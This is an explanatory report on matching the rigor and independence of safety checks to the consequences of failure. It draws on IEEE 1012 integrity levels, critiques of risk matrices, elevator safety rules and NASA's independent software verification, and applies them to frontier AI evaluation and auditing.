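# Scaling the rigor and independence of AI evaluation to the consequences of failure

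## What it means to match checking to the consequences of failure

Engineers who build aircraft, spacecraft, elevators and other machines that can kill people decide how rigorously to check each part based on how much harm its failure would do and how likely that failure is. In several of these fields, the same assessment also determines who does the checking: the people who built the part, colleagues in another department, or an outside body. The practice is decades old. The first edition of IEEE 1012, a standard on checking software from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, appeared in 1986 and already specified a minimum set of checks for critical software, according to the list of past editions in IEEE (2025). Researchers and lawmakers now want something similar for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems at a given time.

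No project can check everything. A program can encounter unlimited combinations of conditions, but testers can run only a finite number of tests, so a project has to settle for what the 2004 edition of the IEEE standard (IEEE, 2005) calls "a reasonable body of evidence". Checking also takes money and time. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating computer security products, has seven levels. The University of Texas at Austin's lecture slides, *Common Criteria Evaluations*, put an evaluation at the second level at $100,000 to $170,000 and four to six months, and one at the fourth level at $300,000 to $750,000 and one to two years. Some checks can also do harm. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, warns in *Thorough examinations and inspections of lifting equipment* that some overload tests can damage the equipment.

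### Verification, validation and risk

Verification means checking that a product meets its stated requirements. Validation means checking that it does what its users need in its real setting. The two are often paired, but it is easy to do one well and neglect the other.

Engineers verify an elevator brake by loading the car to the specified weight and confirming that the brake stops it within the specified distance. They validate the brake by asking whether the specification suits the building. If the designers assumed an office block but the elevator went into a hospital, where staff push beds and heavy equipment into the car all day, the brake could pass every test and still be unsuitable for the building.

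Evaluation is the broader term, and the usual one in AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of AI companies, uses it for any activity that measures or analyzes the properties of AI models, AI systems or the organizations that operate them. The paper also uses "verification" a little more loosely than engineers do, to mean confirming that any particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power used to train a model.

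Consequence is how bad the result of a failure would be; American defense documents call it severity. If the display that shows the floor number sticks on 4, a few people get out at the wrong floor, whereas people can die if the brake fails. This difference would justify treating the two parts differently even if they broke down equally often, and British practice does so. *Thorough examination and testing of lifts* (2008), a Health and Safety Executive leaflet for elevator owners, lists eleven groups of parts that an examiner should cover, including braking systems, suspension ropes and the interlocks that keep the doors shut. The list is not exhaustive, but it does not name the display. An owner who learns of a serious and significant defect must take the elevator out of service immediately, which a stuck floor number would be very unlikely to require.

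Likelihood is how probable the failure is, and risk combines it with consequence. Raja and Ng, in *PESSRA in Lifts and Escalators*, an overview of electronic safety devices for people who work on elevators, show how the combination can turn into a requirement. Suppose an elevator makes an uncontrolled movement once every five years, or 0.2 times a year, and suppose one such movement in a hundred kills someone. Multiplying the two gives 0.002 fatal incidents a year, or two in a thousand years. The rate that safety engineers generally tolerate for the public is 0.00001 a year, one in 100,000 years. To close the gap, the designers add an electronic controller that steps in when the car moves uncontrollably. Dividing the tolerable rate by the actual one gives the share of those occasions on which the controller may fail:

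0.00001 ÷ 0.002 = 0.005

So the controller may fail at most five times in a thousand. That puts it in the second of four "safety integrity levels", which allows one to ten failures per thousand. An emergency-stop switch has to reach the third level, which allows one to ten failures per ten thousand and is the highest the elevator industry uses.

The arithmetic is simple, but all of it depends on knowing the first two numbers, which are how often elevators move when they should not and how often those movements kill someone.

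### Rigor and independence

Once engineers have judged the risk, they can scale two separate things.

Rigor here means how many checks the evaluators do, how deep the checks go and how formally they record them. (IEEE 1012 uses "intensity" for the range of conditions covered and "rigor" for formal techniques and records, but here "rigor" includes both.) The standard gives the example of a hazard analysis, a search for ways a system could cause harm. For software in the standard's top grade, the analysts might trace failures down to individual modules and document the whole analysis formally. One grade lower, they might consider only the significant failures and write them up informally as part of a design review.

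Checking also varies in independence, meaning how separate the checkers are from the builders. Technical independence depends on whether the checkers worked on the system, managerial independence on whom they answer to, and financial independence on who controls their budget.

A check can be rigorous but not very independent, or the reverse. The 2004 edition of IEEE 1012 requires more rigor for more critical software but does not assign the work to any particular organization, so a developer's own staff could carry out the most exhaustive analysis in the standard and then report to the manager who wants to ship. Similarly, before an electronic safety device for elevators goes into service, an approved laboratory has to put it through vibration, bumping and temperature tests and examine its software. Raja and Ng explain that this laboratory may be an accredited third party or may belong to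 a manufacturer, provided a national authority has approved the manufacturer's quality-assurance system. The tests are the same in both cases, but a manufacturer's laboratory is less independent of the builder.

In the opposite case, a research group takes no money from an AI company and has no wish to please it. The company lets the group send requests to a new model for three weeks, through the same kind of interface that customers use, and hands over a few documents. The group has no reason to shade its findings, but its report will still be shallow because the group had little time and access. Brundage and colleagues describe an audit of about this depth as the lowest of their four levels. They say it would miss abilities that take skill to draw out of a model, differences between what a company's documents describe and what its staff do, and anything the company has chosen to hide.

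Rule-makers have scaled rigor and independence in different ways. In Britain, examiners must examine equipment that lifts people every six months and most other lifting equipment every twelve, unless a competent person has drawn up a different schedule. The independence requirement is the same whether an elevator carries passengers or crates. The examiner may work for the owner, but must be able to report "without fear or favour", in the words of the Health and Safety Executive. The examiner also can't be the person who does the routine maintenance, because that person would be assessing their own work.

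Computer security has gone further. The European Union's *Cybersecurity Act* (2019), which sets the framework for certifying digital products and services, requires deeper evaluation as risk rises and lets manufacturers assess their own products only where the risk is low. Anything riskier needs a certificate from someone else. The Common Criteria work similarly in the United States, where only the National Security Agency tests products at the top three levels, according to the University of Texas at Austin slides.

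A regulator who has settled how bad a failure would be still has to decide how rigorous the checks should be and how independent the checkers should be. It may well be right to raise both together, but the case for independence needs its own evidence, because evidence that deeper checks find more faults would not show that outsiders find more than insiders do.

### Grading the thing and grading the check

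Safety rules are full of numbered levels, and the levels do not all measure the same sort of thing.

An integrity level is a grade given to a system or component based on the consequence and likelihood of its failure. It sets the minimum checking required. The brake would get a high level and the display a low one. Under IEEE 1012, an element whose failure would not affect the system's operation may not need a level.

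An assurance level indicates how much confidence a check's conclusion deserves. The Cybersecurity Act defines three levels. For "basic", evaluators must at least review the technical documentation. For "substantial", they must look for publicly known vulnerabilities and test that the security functions work. For "high", they must also do penetration testing, attacking the product as a skilled intruder would. Under the act's definition, an assurance level "as such does not measure the security" of the product.

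The warning is needed because a certificate marked "high" reads like praise, when it means that evaluators looked hard. According to the University of Texas at Austin slides, Common Criteria certification likewise means that the evaluation was careful and in good faith, but leaves open whether the product is suitable or secure. Brundage and colleagues write that an auditor could, in principle, reach a high-assurance conclusion that a company's safeguards are very poor.

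The two kinds of grade are confused partly because they ought to be related. The European Union requires the assurance level to suit the probability and impact of an incident, and Brundage and colleagues recommend basing the choice partly on the consequences of an error in the audit. If everyone did this, more dangerous things would be checked more thoroughly, and an observer could infer one grade from the other fairly accurately.

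A product's assurance level doesn't necessarily match its risk. A manufacturer could commission a year-long audit of an elevator display and earn a high assurance level for a part that can hurt nobody. European cybersecurity certification is also voluntary unless another law requires it, so a risky product can be sold with a low assurance level or none, which is the dangerous kind of mismatch. A buyer would be wrong to take a missing assurance level as a sign that the product is low-risk.

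A safety level for equipment also can't be converted into an audit level for an AI company, even when the two share a number. Level 3 for an emergency-stop switch specifies how rarely the switch may fail, while Level 3 on the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose describes an audit in which the auditors spend years with access to everything relevant inside a company.

A weak check can still be useful, depending on what it finds. An afternoon of testing is enough if evaluators discover that a model will write working attack code. They learn much less from three weeks of finding nothing, since the model may have the ability and they may have failed to bring it out, so a low assurance level is most concerning when the evaluation finds no dangerous ability.

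### How people evaluate frontier AI

The best-known evaluations of frontier AI are capability tests, in which evaluators give a model tasks to see whether it can do something dangerous, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or helping to make a biological weapon. In red-teaming, evaluators act as attackers and try to make the system behave in ways its developer meant to prevent. In safeguard reviews, they examine the barriers meant to stop people from using a dangerous ability. One method is to compare how the system behaves with and without the filters that block certain requests and answers. Other evaluators rely mainly on documents and interviews. They read a company's risk reports, which explain how dangerous the company believes its models are and why, and ask staff whether the company follows its written procedures.

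AI evaluation lacks an agreed list of requirements to verify the product against, which an engineer used to IEEE 1012 would expect. This is a problem for the new American laws and bills on independent verification organizations, bodies that a government would license or designate to check AI systems against set criteria. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November 2026 those criteria were still incomplete, and that state and federal versions did not match.

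Frontier companies also still largely control what evaluators assess, who conducts the tests, who pays and what the public gets to read, according to Kalkar and colleagues. They cite reports of developers limiting what outsiders may see and demanding results on very short deadlines. Brundage and colleagues found earlier in the year that outsiders usually get access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the companies, which may change some of this. For now, the depth of a check and the independence of the checkers depend much more on what a developer will agree to than on how much harm its system could do.

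Even a regulator with full powers would have to decide what to grade. An elevator brake has one function, but a frontier model is used for whatever its customers choose. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the same model may screen job applicants in one office and draft emails in another, and suggest that only the first use may need an independent evaluation. They conclude that the need for one depends on the setting, and that a finding from one setting should not automatically be applied to another. Brundage and colleagues would audit the developer, because an improvement there reaches every product built on its models, and because a model can do harm inside the company before any customer uses it. They accept that particular high-risk uses need their own checks as well. The two positions are compatible, but they differ on what would be assigned an integrity level.

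How deeply evaluators check a brake or a flight computer depends on the consequences of its failure. Can the same be true for a frontier AI system, and should those consequences also determine how independent of the developer the evaluators must be?

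## The IEEE 1012 standard and its four integrity levels

Under IEEE 1012, engineers consider what would happen if a piece of software failed, assign it an integrity level from 1 (the lowest) to 4, and look up the minimum checks for that level. The 2004 edition, written for software, sets out the whole process. IEEE has revised the standard three times since then and kept the levels.

The standard is voluntary. On a project that adopts it, the customer, supplier, developer and any regulator or similar authority should agree on the integrity levels, so the developer has a say in how much its own work is checked.

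### Two ways to grade a failure

The standard contains two example schemes for assigning levels. A project can use either one, or it can use its own scheme if it maps its levels onto the standard's and records the mapping.

One scheme, in an annex, is a risk matrix, a table that combines the consequence of an error with a likelihood. Likelihood falls from left to right:

| Consequence | Reasonable | Probable | Occasional | Infrequent |
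|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 4 | 4 | 3 or 4 | 3 |
| Critical | 4 | 3 or 4 | 3 | 1 or 2 |
| Marginal | 3 | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| Negligible | 2 | 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 |

The annex defines the four consequences roughly as follows:

- **Catastrophic:** people die, the whole mission fails, the system loses its security and safety, or the financial or social loss is extensive.
- **Critical:** someone suffers a major and permanent injury, part of the mission fails, the system takes major damage, or the financial or social loss is major.
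- **Marginal:** someone suffers a severe injury or illness, a secondary mission goes less well, or there is some financial or social loss.
- **Negligible:** someone suffers a minor injury or illness, the system performs slightly worse, or the operator is inconvenienced.

The columns in this table describe how likely the system is to enter an operating state that triggers a software error. Software doesn't wear out as a steel cable does. An error is in the code from the day a programmer writes it, but it does harm only when the system enters such a state. The annex attaches no numbers to words such as "occasional", although it notes that some industries use probabilities instead.

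Six of the sixteen cells hold two levels. IEEE made the levels overlap so that a project could apply its own idea of acceptable risk and account for measures that would prevent or limit the harm. Two competent teams can therefore give the same software different levels, and a team short of money can pick the lower one without breaking any rule.

The other scheme, in the main text, drops likelihood and considers whether mitigation is possible:

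| Level | Result if the software fails | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Grave: loss of life, loss of the system, or economic or social loss | None possible |
| 3 | Serious: the system cannot do what it is for, with permanent injury, major degradation, or economic or social impact | Partial to complete |
| 2 | Minor: one intended function fails | Complete |
| 1 | Negligible | Not required |

This version suits a new system, because engineers may know whether there is a backup even if they have no idea how often a dangerous state will arise. But it doesn't clearly cover a failure that could kill someone when a backup would probably prevent the death. Level 4 is for cases in which no mitigation is possible, and the description of level 3 includes permanent injury but not death, so the team would have to decide which level fits better.

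### What a level requires

The level determines which tasks the checkers must do and how thoroughly they must do them. Projects can add optional tasks to the minimum.

A hazard analysis, for example, may go down to individual modules at level 4 but cover only the significant failures at level 3. At the concept stage, the checkers identify how the system could cause harm, assess how severe and how probable each harm is, and look for ways to mitigate it. They update the analysis as the project moves through testing, installation and operation.

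Testing requirements differ most between levels 2 and 3. At levels 3 and 4, the checkers run their own tests on the integrated software and on the complete system. At levels 1 and 2, they read the developer's test results and decide whether the software passed. For acceptance testing, which helps the customer decide whether to take delivery, the checkers run their own tests at levels 3 and 4 and rely on the customer's results at level 2. Level 1 has no acceptance test requirements. A project that successfully argues for moving its software from level 3 to level 2 therefore avoids a round of testing by the checkers.

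Several rules stop a project from grading each part as if it stood alone:

- The system as a whole takes the highest level of any of its elements.
- A component that can influence a higher-level component takes the higher level.
- A tool that inserts or translates code, such as an optimizing compiler, takes the level of the software it affects.
- Software from an earlier project needs a level that reflects its new use.

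The checkers must also document the basis for each level and review the levels throughout development, because a design change can raise or lower them. They can recommend changes that would reduce a level, such as adding a backup.

Reused software can be hard to check because the original requirements or source code may be missing. The standard lists fallbacks in order of preference. First, checkers can substitute other tasks, such as black-box testing, in which they feed the software inputs and examine only its outputs. IEEE warns that this will miss errors that don't show up in the outputs. Next, checkers can draw on other sources, including the software's operating history and interviews with its users. They can then reconstruct the code from the finished program, or build a prototype and compare its behavior with the original's. As a last resort, they can combine different kinds of circumstantial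 evidence.

The level is a strong default, so if the checkers still can't reach the depth it calls for, the project may use the software anyway, provided that it recognizes the risk and accounts for it in its plans. IEEE also states that following the standard does not guarantee that a system will meet its objectives or avoid killing anyone.

### Grading a crewed spacecraft

Suppose that engineers use the matrix to grade three software functions on a spacecraft that takes a crew into orbit and back.

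The first function fires the engine that slows the craft for its return to Earth. An error could strand the crew, so the consequence is rated catastrophic. Every flight ends with this maneuver, so the operating state is rated "reasonable", the most likely category. Together, these two ratings put the function at level 4.

The second function pulls the crew capsule away from the rocket if the rocket fails during launch. An error here could also kill the crew, but launch failures are rare, so the engineers classify the operating state as infrequent and assign the function level 3.

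The third function runs a camera that photographs a plant experiment, which is a secondary aim of the mission. Losing the pictures would be a marginal consequence. If trouble is likely only when the camera's memory fills up, the engineers might rate that state as occasional, and the matrix allows level 2 or level 1. They choose level 1 because an astronaut could take the pictures by hand.

The spacecraft as a whole gets level 4 because its return engine does.

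The escape function drops a level because the emergency it exists for is rare, even though nothing else could save the crew at that moment. The scheme based on mitigation would put it at level 4, which seems better for equipment whose only purpose is to protect people in an emergency.

Suppose that, late in the design, the engineers save weight by moving the camera software onto the computer that controls the return engine. If a fault in the camera software could fill the shared memory and delay the engine, the camera software rises from level 1 to level 4. The checkers must then test it themselves. A separate computer may be cheaper, so the rule gives designers a good reason to keep minor software away from critical software.

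### Three kinds of independence

A second annex defines independent verification and validation as verification and validation by people outside the development organization. It divides independence into three parts.

**Technical independence** means that the checkers did not help develop the software. They form their own understanding of the problem and of how the system solves it, because people close to a solution tend to overlook its subtle errors. They also use their own tools, though they may share a compiler with the developers, or a simulator that would cost too much to duplicate. They must first test a shared tool for errors that could hide errors in the software, unless it is an off-the-shelf tool with a long history of use.

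**Managerial independence** means the checkers belong to an organization separate from the developers and the program managers. They choose which parts of the system to examine, which methods to use, when to work and which problems to pursue. They send their findings to the developers and program managers at the same time, without first needing the developers' approval. The developers must not pressure them, directly or indirectly.

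**Financial independence** means that an organization other than the developer controls the checkers' budget. Otherwise, the developer could divert the money before the checkers finish, or use it to influence them.

The annex then describes five common arrangements and rates each as having rigorous, conditional or minimal independence of each kind:

| Form | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial | Associated level |
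|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organization | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous | 4 |
| Modified | An organization chosen by the main contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous | 3 |
| Integrated | A separate organization working beside the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous | None given |
| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably people who did not build the software | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | None given |
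| Embedded | The developer's own staff, working beside the builders | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | None given |

The modified form is common in large programs. The customer hires one main contractor to manage the program, and that contractor picks both the companies that help build the system and the company that checks it. The checkers have their own staff and budget, but they report to a company that does at least some of the building.

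Integrated checkers give up some technical independence for speed. They review unfinished work and attend the developers' inspections, so the developers hear about problems quickly, but the checkers may start to think like the developers.

Internal checkers know the system well. However, they may share the assumptions that led to an error, feel pressure from colleagues, and lose money and time when development runs late. Embedded checkers mostly confirm that the developers follow their procedures, and they have no specific assignment to question the design or run independent tests. (At AI companies, "embedded" evaluators are outsiders who have been let in, which is nearly the opposite arrangement.)

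The standard's glossary reserves the term "independent verification and validation" for work by an organization that is independent in all three ways, and only the classical form fully qualifies. The annex uses the term more loosely, for every form except the embedded one. When a company says it has had independent verification and validation, its customers should find out which form it used, because the checkers may have been its own employees.

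The link between levels and forms is also looser than the table suggests. The annex is guidance, and the mandatory part of the standard only requires the checkers to establish what degree of independence the project needs, "if any". According to the annex, level 4 software generally needs the classical form because of other regulations and standards that apply to the project. The annex lists the modified form as appropriate for level 3 and recommends no particular form for levels 1 and 2. It explains why each kind of independence should help but gives no data on whether more independent checkers find more errors.

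### Can a matrix rank risks correctly?

Software assigned the wrong level gets the wrong checks, and risk matrices can produce wrong levels even when everyone uses them honestly. In a mathematical analysis, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. One reason is that a single category can hold very different risks. For example, the IEEE matrix classifies both software that could kill one person and software that could kill three hundred as catastrophic.

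A matrix can also put two risks in the wrong order. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats an example from Cox about two fuel leaks, graded with an old American military matrix. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency category, but each spill from the second leak is more severe, so the second leak rates as a high risk and the first as a medium one. Over a week, however, the first leak spills:

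1 ounce × 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds

That is more than five times as much as the second. The IEEE matrix would produce the same error if engineers rated the small spills negligible and the large spill marginal, since the small spills would get level 2 and the large one level 3.

Cox's most damaging result concerns hazards that become rarer as they become more severe. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, expect this pattern to be common, because people work hard to prevent the worst accidents. Suppose that a matrix scores frequency and severity from 0 to 1 and calls anything below 0.5 low. A hazard that is low on both counts is a low risk, and one that is high on just one count is a medium risk. Suppose also that the frequency of every hazard equals 0.75 minus its severity. Two such hazards might look like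 this:

| Hazard | Severity | Frequency | Severity × frequency | Matrix rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |
| B | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.14 | Low |

Hazard B carries four times the risk of hazard A but gets the lower rating. Under this rule, every low-rated hazard carries more risk than every medium-rated one, so ranking them by coin toss would work better than using the matrix.

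Cox also set three conditions that a matrix must meet to avoid the worst errors. Everything in the top category must be riskier than everything in the bottom one. A small rise in both frequency and severity must not move a hazard straight from the bottom category to the top. Equal risks should get equal ratings, at least in the top and bottom categories. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post for project managers, explains the argument.

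These modest-sounding conditions rule out most designs. On a graph of frequency against severity, points of equal risk form a curve, which cuts across the rectangular cells of a matrix. A curve for a small enough risk passes through every cell in the lowest-frequency row and the lowest-severity column. Each of these cells therefore contains some hazards that are no riskier than some in the safest corner cell, so none of these cells can belong to the top category. Cox uses the other two conditions to show that they must all belong to the bottom category.

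The IEEE matrix avoids the most obvious faults. It never assigns level 4 to an infrequent or negligible hazard, and no level 4 cell shares a side with a level 1 cell. But it breaks the stricter rule by putting an infrequent catastrophe at level 3 instead of level 1.

IEEE has the stronger argument here. Cox's theorem is about ranking hazards by frequency times severity, with the lowest frequency category extending down to zero. An integrity level instead determines how thoroughly to check something. Early in a project, "infrequent" may be little more than the designers' hope, and checking is how they find out whether they were right. If a possible catastrophe were assigned to level 1 based on that guess, it would get the least scrutiny of anything in the system.

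The objection about inputs is harder to answer. Cox points out that different people can give opposite ratings to the same risk, because the categories need interpretation. Krisper finds this problem in the car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, which separates situations that most drivers meet "a few times a year" from those that an average driver meets once a month or more. It is unclear which category covers a situation that arises six times a year. Krisper says a borderline decision that moves a component from the highest grade to the next one down can halve the development effort. Anyone paying for that effort has a reason to argue for the lower grade, and the two-level cells in the IEEE matrix leave room for the same argument.

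### The case for keeping matrices

Talbot (2023), in *What's wrong with risk matrices?*, replies that many critics blame the matrix for flaws in the method of using it, and that they may have used matrices badly themselves and assume others do the same. Talbot also compares studying a poorly defined matrix apart from its inputs to finding a drug's lethal dose in a laboratory, which reveals little about how people take the drug. Talbot (2018) lists what matrices are good for, including prompting discussion, bringing some consistency to priorities and drawing attention to the largest risks, and adds that the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating.

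That defense is fair for a workshop, where people can discuss a rating and then ignore it, but weaker for IEEE 1012, where the rating determines the minimum checks.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's warning by grading twelve infection hazards from blood transfusions, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. The more severe infections were rarer, with a correlation of −0.81, but the matrix still separated low risks from medium ones correctly. Its low category, however, contained risks that differed by a factor of a thousand. They produced a reversal only after generating extra hazards that fitted the pattern in the data. They concluded that people should keep using matrices to inform decisions, but not to make them.

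Quantifying risk still requires judgment. Krisper wants to replace matrices with fully quantitative methods, in which analysts estimate ranges of real values and simulate the possible losses. Vatanpour and colleagues calculated risk by multiplying each infection's frequency among donors by a severity score. Epstein-Barr virus, with a frequency of 0.9 and a severity of 100, scored 90. HIV, with a frequency of one in a million and a severity of 100,000, scored 0.1. Taken literally, these results make Epstein-Barr 900 times the greater risk, but the ratio depends on the severity scores the researchers chose. Multiplication makes such choices easier to see and challenge.

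Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) write in *How People Understand Risk Matrices* that most of the theoretical criticism also concerns matrices with numbers on their axes, and that they found little research on matrices that use only words, as the IEEE one does. In two randomized experiments with 2,699 people in total, they found that a matrix did not always help people understand risks better than a short text did. The participants were members of the public looking at flood risks, so the results may not carry over to engineers grading software.

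The matrix is a reasonable way to set a minimum, especially when there is no good data on how often a failure will occur. It is least reliable for rare and severe failures. A project can compensate by choosing the higher level wherever a cell offers two, and by grading its emergency equipment on consequence and mitigation instead of using the matrix.

### The 2024 edition

The 2012 edition extended the standard from software to whole systems, and its table of contents lists separate clauses for systems, software and hardware (IEEE, 2012). The 2016 edition added hardware to the title. IEEE approved the current edition in November 2024 and published it in August 2025.

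IEEE's summary of the new edition still ties the requirements to integrity levels, and its wording is almost identical to the summary of the previous edition (IEEE, 2017). The visible change is in how the standard organizes the work. For the 2016 edition, IEEE listed separate groups of processes for implementing, supporting and reusing software. For the 2024 edition, it lists only four groups, none specific to software: agreements between customer and supplier, the organization's support for its projects, technical management and technical work.

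IEEE's public pages do not cover the current matrix, the minimum tasks or the forms of independence, so any of these may differ from the 2004 versions.

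## NASA's independent checking of flight software

IEEE 1012 lets each project decide how independent its checkers should be, but NASA requires independent verification and validation (IV&V) of software for any project that carries astronauts, costs more than $1 billion or takes significant radioactive material into space. A NASA facility in Fairmont, West Virginia, normally does this work, and the project neither runs nor pays for the facility.

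### From Challenger to Fairmont

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing its seven astronauts. The accident changed how NASA checks software, although software did not cause it. *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (2014), an audit by the agency's Office of Inspector General, covers this history. NASA set up a headquarters safety office in 1986 in response to the presidential commission on the accident. Two years later, the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science and engineering, learned that the company that wrote the Shuttle's software had also verified and validated it. The Council recommended giving independent verification and validation to bodies separate from the Shuttle program and from the NASA centers that developed and operated the Shuttle.

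The Shuttle program thought its software checking was already independent enough. In 1990 NASA told its safety advisers that tests by the software developers' own contractors counted as part of its independent verification and validation (IV&V). The testers had some technical independence, since they built their own copy of the software and wrote their own tests, but they worked for the developers. A steering group on Shuttle software met only once, in June 1988. It concluded that NASA needed an independent office to oversee the checking, but NASA dissolved the group before it had recommended specific improvements. Program officials disagreed with the group's conclusion, according to *Space Shuttle Software Development* (1991), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Space Station* (1992) reported that NASA had no IV&V for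 the space station's critical flight software either.

NASA hired two outside contractors, Intermetrics and Smith Advanced Technology, to check the Shuttle's software. The Shuttle Program Office was reluctant to keep the arrangement, arguing that it did not reduce risk enough to justify it. A National Research Council committee examined the dispute and published an interim report solely on independent verification and validation (IV&V) in July 1992. The committee pointed out that the presidential commission, an earlier Council committee, a House committee and the GAO had all called for more oversight and for independent evaluation of the software.

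*An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) is still a useful guide to what independent checkers can do. It is the final report of a National Research Council committee chaired by Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist then at the University of Washington. The report describes any independent verification and validation (IV&V) effort by its orientation, scope and independence.

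Orientation is whether the checkers study the developers' process or their product. They study the process by sitting in on reviews and auditing whether the developers follow their procedures. They study the product by analyzing the requirements, design and code and running their own tests. The committee wanted both, because checkers who look only at the process miss problems and an exhaustive review of the product costs too much.

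The scope of IV&V can be comprehensive, covering all the software and hardware functions in depth, focused on only the most critical functions, or limited. A limited effort may amount to cursory monitoring, which the committee thought provided little assurance that software would work in unusual conditions. Ideally, a project's needs would determine the scope, but the available money often does. If an undiscovered error would be very costly, the committee wanted the scope increased "regardless of the cost", especially when developers were making large changes against a critical deadline. It also observed that such deadlines, combined with tight budgets, can push managers to cut IV&V instead.

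The Shuttle's independent checking focused on the product. Intermetrics worked mainly on the software for ascent and descent, and turned to other parts only after the program identified them as pressing. The two contractors reported to NASA at the same level as the developers, which is the "modified" form of independence in IEEE 1012. The safety office at Johnson Space Center in Houston reported to the center's director instead of the Shuttle program, but got some of its money for this work from the program. The committee described a more independent arrangement, which the Air Force and Navy sometimes used, where the contractor reports to a group entirely outside the program. At NASA, that group could be the headquarters safety office.

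The National Research Council committee found the Shuttle's verification and validation generally good, but identified gaps in the analysis of requirements, the interactions between subsystems, new hardware and software platforms, and unusual operating conditions. It also reported a perception that development contractors could withhold vital information from overseers by calling it proprietary, but did not say whether the perception was correct.

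Nine months before the interim report, an October 1991 act of Congress required NASA to give West Virginia University $10 million to establish an IV&V facility. The Fairmont building was finished in May 1994 and cost $12 million. NASA's headquarters safety office became responsible for the program, so its staff now have the kind of outside reporting line that Leveson's committee described.

### Which missions must have it

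NASA's current rule is in NASA's *SWE-141*, a page of the agency's software engineering handbook. It covers three groups of projects:

- **Category 1:** human spaceflight, projects that will cost more than $1 billion over their lifetime, and projects with significant radioactive material.
- **Category 2 with a Class A or Class B payload:** projects that cost between $250 million and $1 billion, or cheaper ones with high priority, if the payload is also in one of NASA's top two risk classes.
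- **Others:** any project that the head of one of NASA's mission directorates selects. The directorates are the divisions that run its missions.

The payload classes reflect how much NASA would lose if a payload failed. A typical Class A payload has very high national significance, a planned life of more than five years and no chance of a second flight. A typical Class B payload has high significance, a planned life of two to five years and few or no alternatives.

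These criteria mostly measure the consequences of failure. Its likelihood enters mainly through Category 2, where the use of new or untested technology can raise a cheaper project's priority. NASA used to weigh both more directly, when the chief engineer's office surveyed software under development across the agency and picked the projects with the greatest likelihood of failure and the worst potential consequences. In 2012 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA and Congress, asked for a fixed threshold above which NASA would either pay for IV&V or have an accountable person formally accept the risk of going without it.

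A fixed threshold is easier to enforce but cruder. It excludes a $200 million mission of ordinary priority, even if its software is error-prone, unless an official adds the mission by name.

The head of a NASA mission directorate can add a project to those that need IV&V, but only the Chief of Safety and Mission Assurance, who leads the headquarters safety office, can excuse one. NASA's *SWE-223*, another handbook page, describes the waiver process. The project explains in writing why less checking would be safe. The safety staff at its NASA center review the request, an advisory board makes a recommendation, and the chief decides. A project that qualifies for IV&V but gets no money from the IV&V program must either pay for the work itself or apply for a waiver.

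Independent verification and validation (IV&V) is supposed to begin early, around the point at which NASA decides whether a project is feasible enough to continue. A mistake in the requirements costs much less to fix before anyone has written code based on it.

### From a list of risks to a list of defects

The developers of a NASA system outnumber its independent checkers by orders of magnitude, according to NASA's handbook page *8.06*. The checkers can't analyze everything, so they start by deciding what to leave out.

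The analysts break the mission into capabilities, such as reaching orbit. For each one, they assess how badly a software failure would affect safety and the mission, and how likely the software is to contain hidden defects. Together, these assessments set the capability's priority, which determines how deeply the analysts examine it. NASA's *IVV 09-1* (2023), the program's procedure, uses this ranking as the project's integrity level scheme.

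This ranking is based on hidden defects rather than how often emergencies arise, so unlike the IEEE matrix, it would not rate crew escape software lower just because launches rarely fail.

The checkers then negotiate a plan with the project. The plan lists the software products they will analyze, the methods and level of rigor they will use, and any parts of the IV&V standard they will apply only partly or not at all. The project's safety authority must agree to the plan. The checkers revise it as they learn more, a practice NASA calls "Follow The Risk".

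The analysts ask three questions: whether the software will do what it should, whether it will avoid doing what it should not, and whether it will respond as expected when something goes wrong. They start with the concept documents and continue through the requirements, design, code and tests to operations and maintenance. They compare the requirements with the mission's goals, and evaluate the requirements as a set because it may take several to achieve one goal. They trace the design back to the requirements, and check the code for errors and security weaknesses. If they discover something at one stage, they may have to reconsider work they had already finished.

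When analysts find a problem, they write it up as an issue. Colleagues give the most serious issues, graded severity 1 or 2, an extra review before they go to the project. This protects the program's credibility, because project engineers who receive a few false alarms may stop reading carefully. The analysts send their findings to the project's managers, engineers and software assurance staff without needing the developers' approval. They also attend the project's formal reviews and recommend whether the project should move to the next stage.

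The analysts only advise the project's managers, who can disagree with the findings and who decide whether to proceed. The program tracks each issue until the project, the program or both close it. If the managers accept a risk, NASA's risk management rules require them to record the decision and the assumptions behind it in the project's risk database. The safety staff also receive the findings, so a manager who rejects one would find it hard to hide.

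### How independent the checkers are

To keep the analysts technically independent, NASA bars them from working for a company associated with the developer and from having any real or perceived conflict of interest. The program has its own testing capability and a common set of analysis tools. In May 2014, 273 people worked for it: 224 contractors, 44 civil servants and 5 university staff. Most worked in Fairmont, but 22 were based at four other NASA centers, closer to the developers.

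The analysts have managerial independence because they report to the headquarters safety office, but they still have some ties to the people they check. They have to negotiate their plan with the project, and the advisory board that recommends which projects to fund has included representatives of the mission directorates, though the safety chief chaired it.

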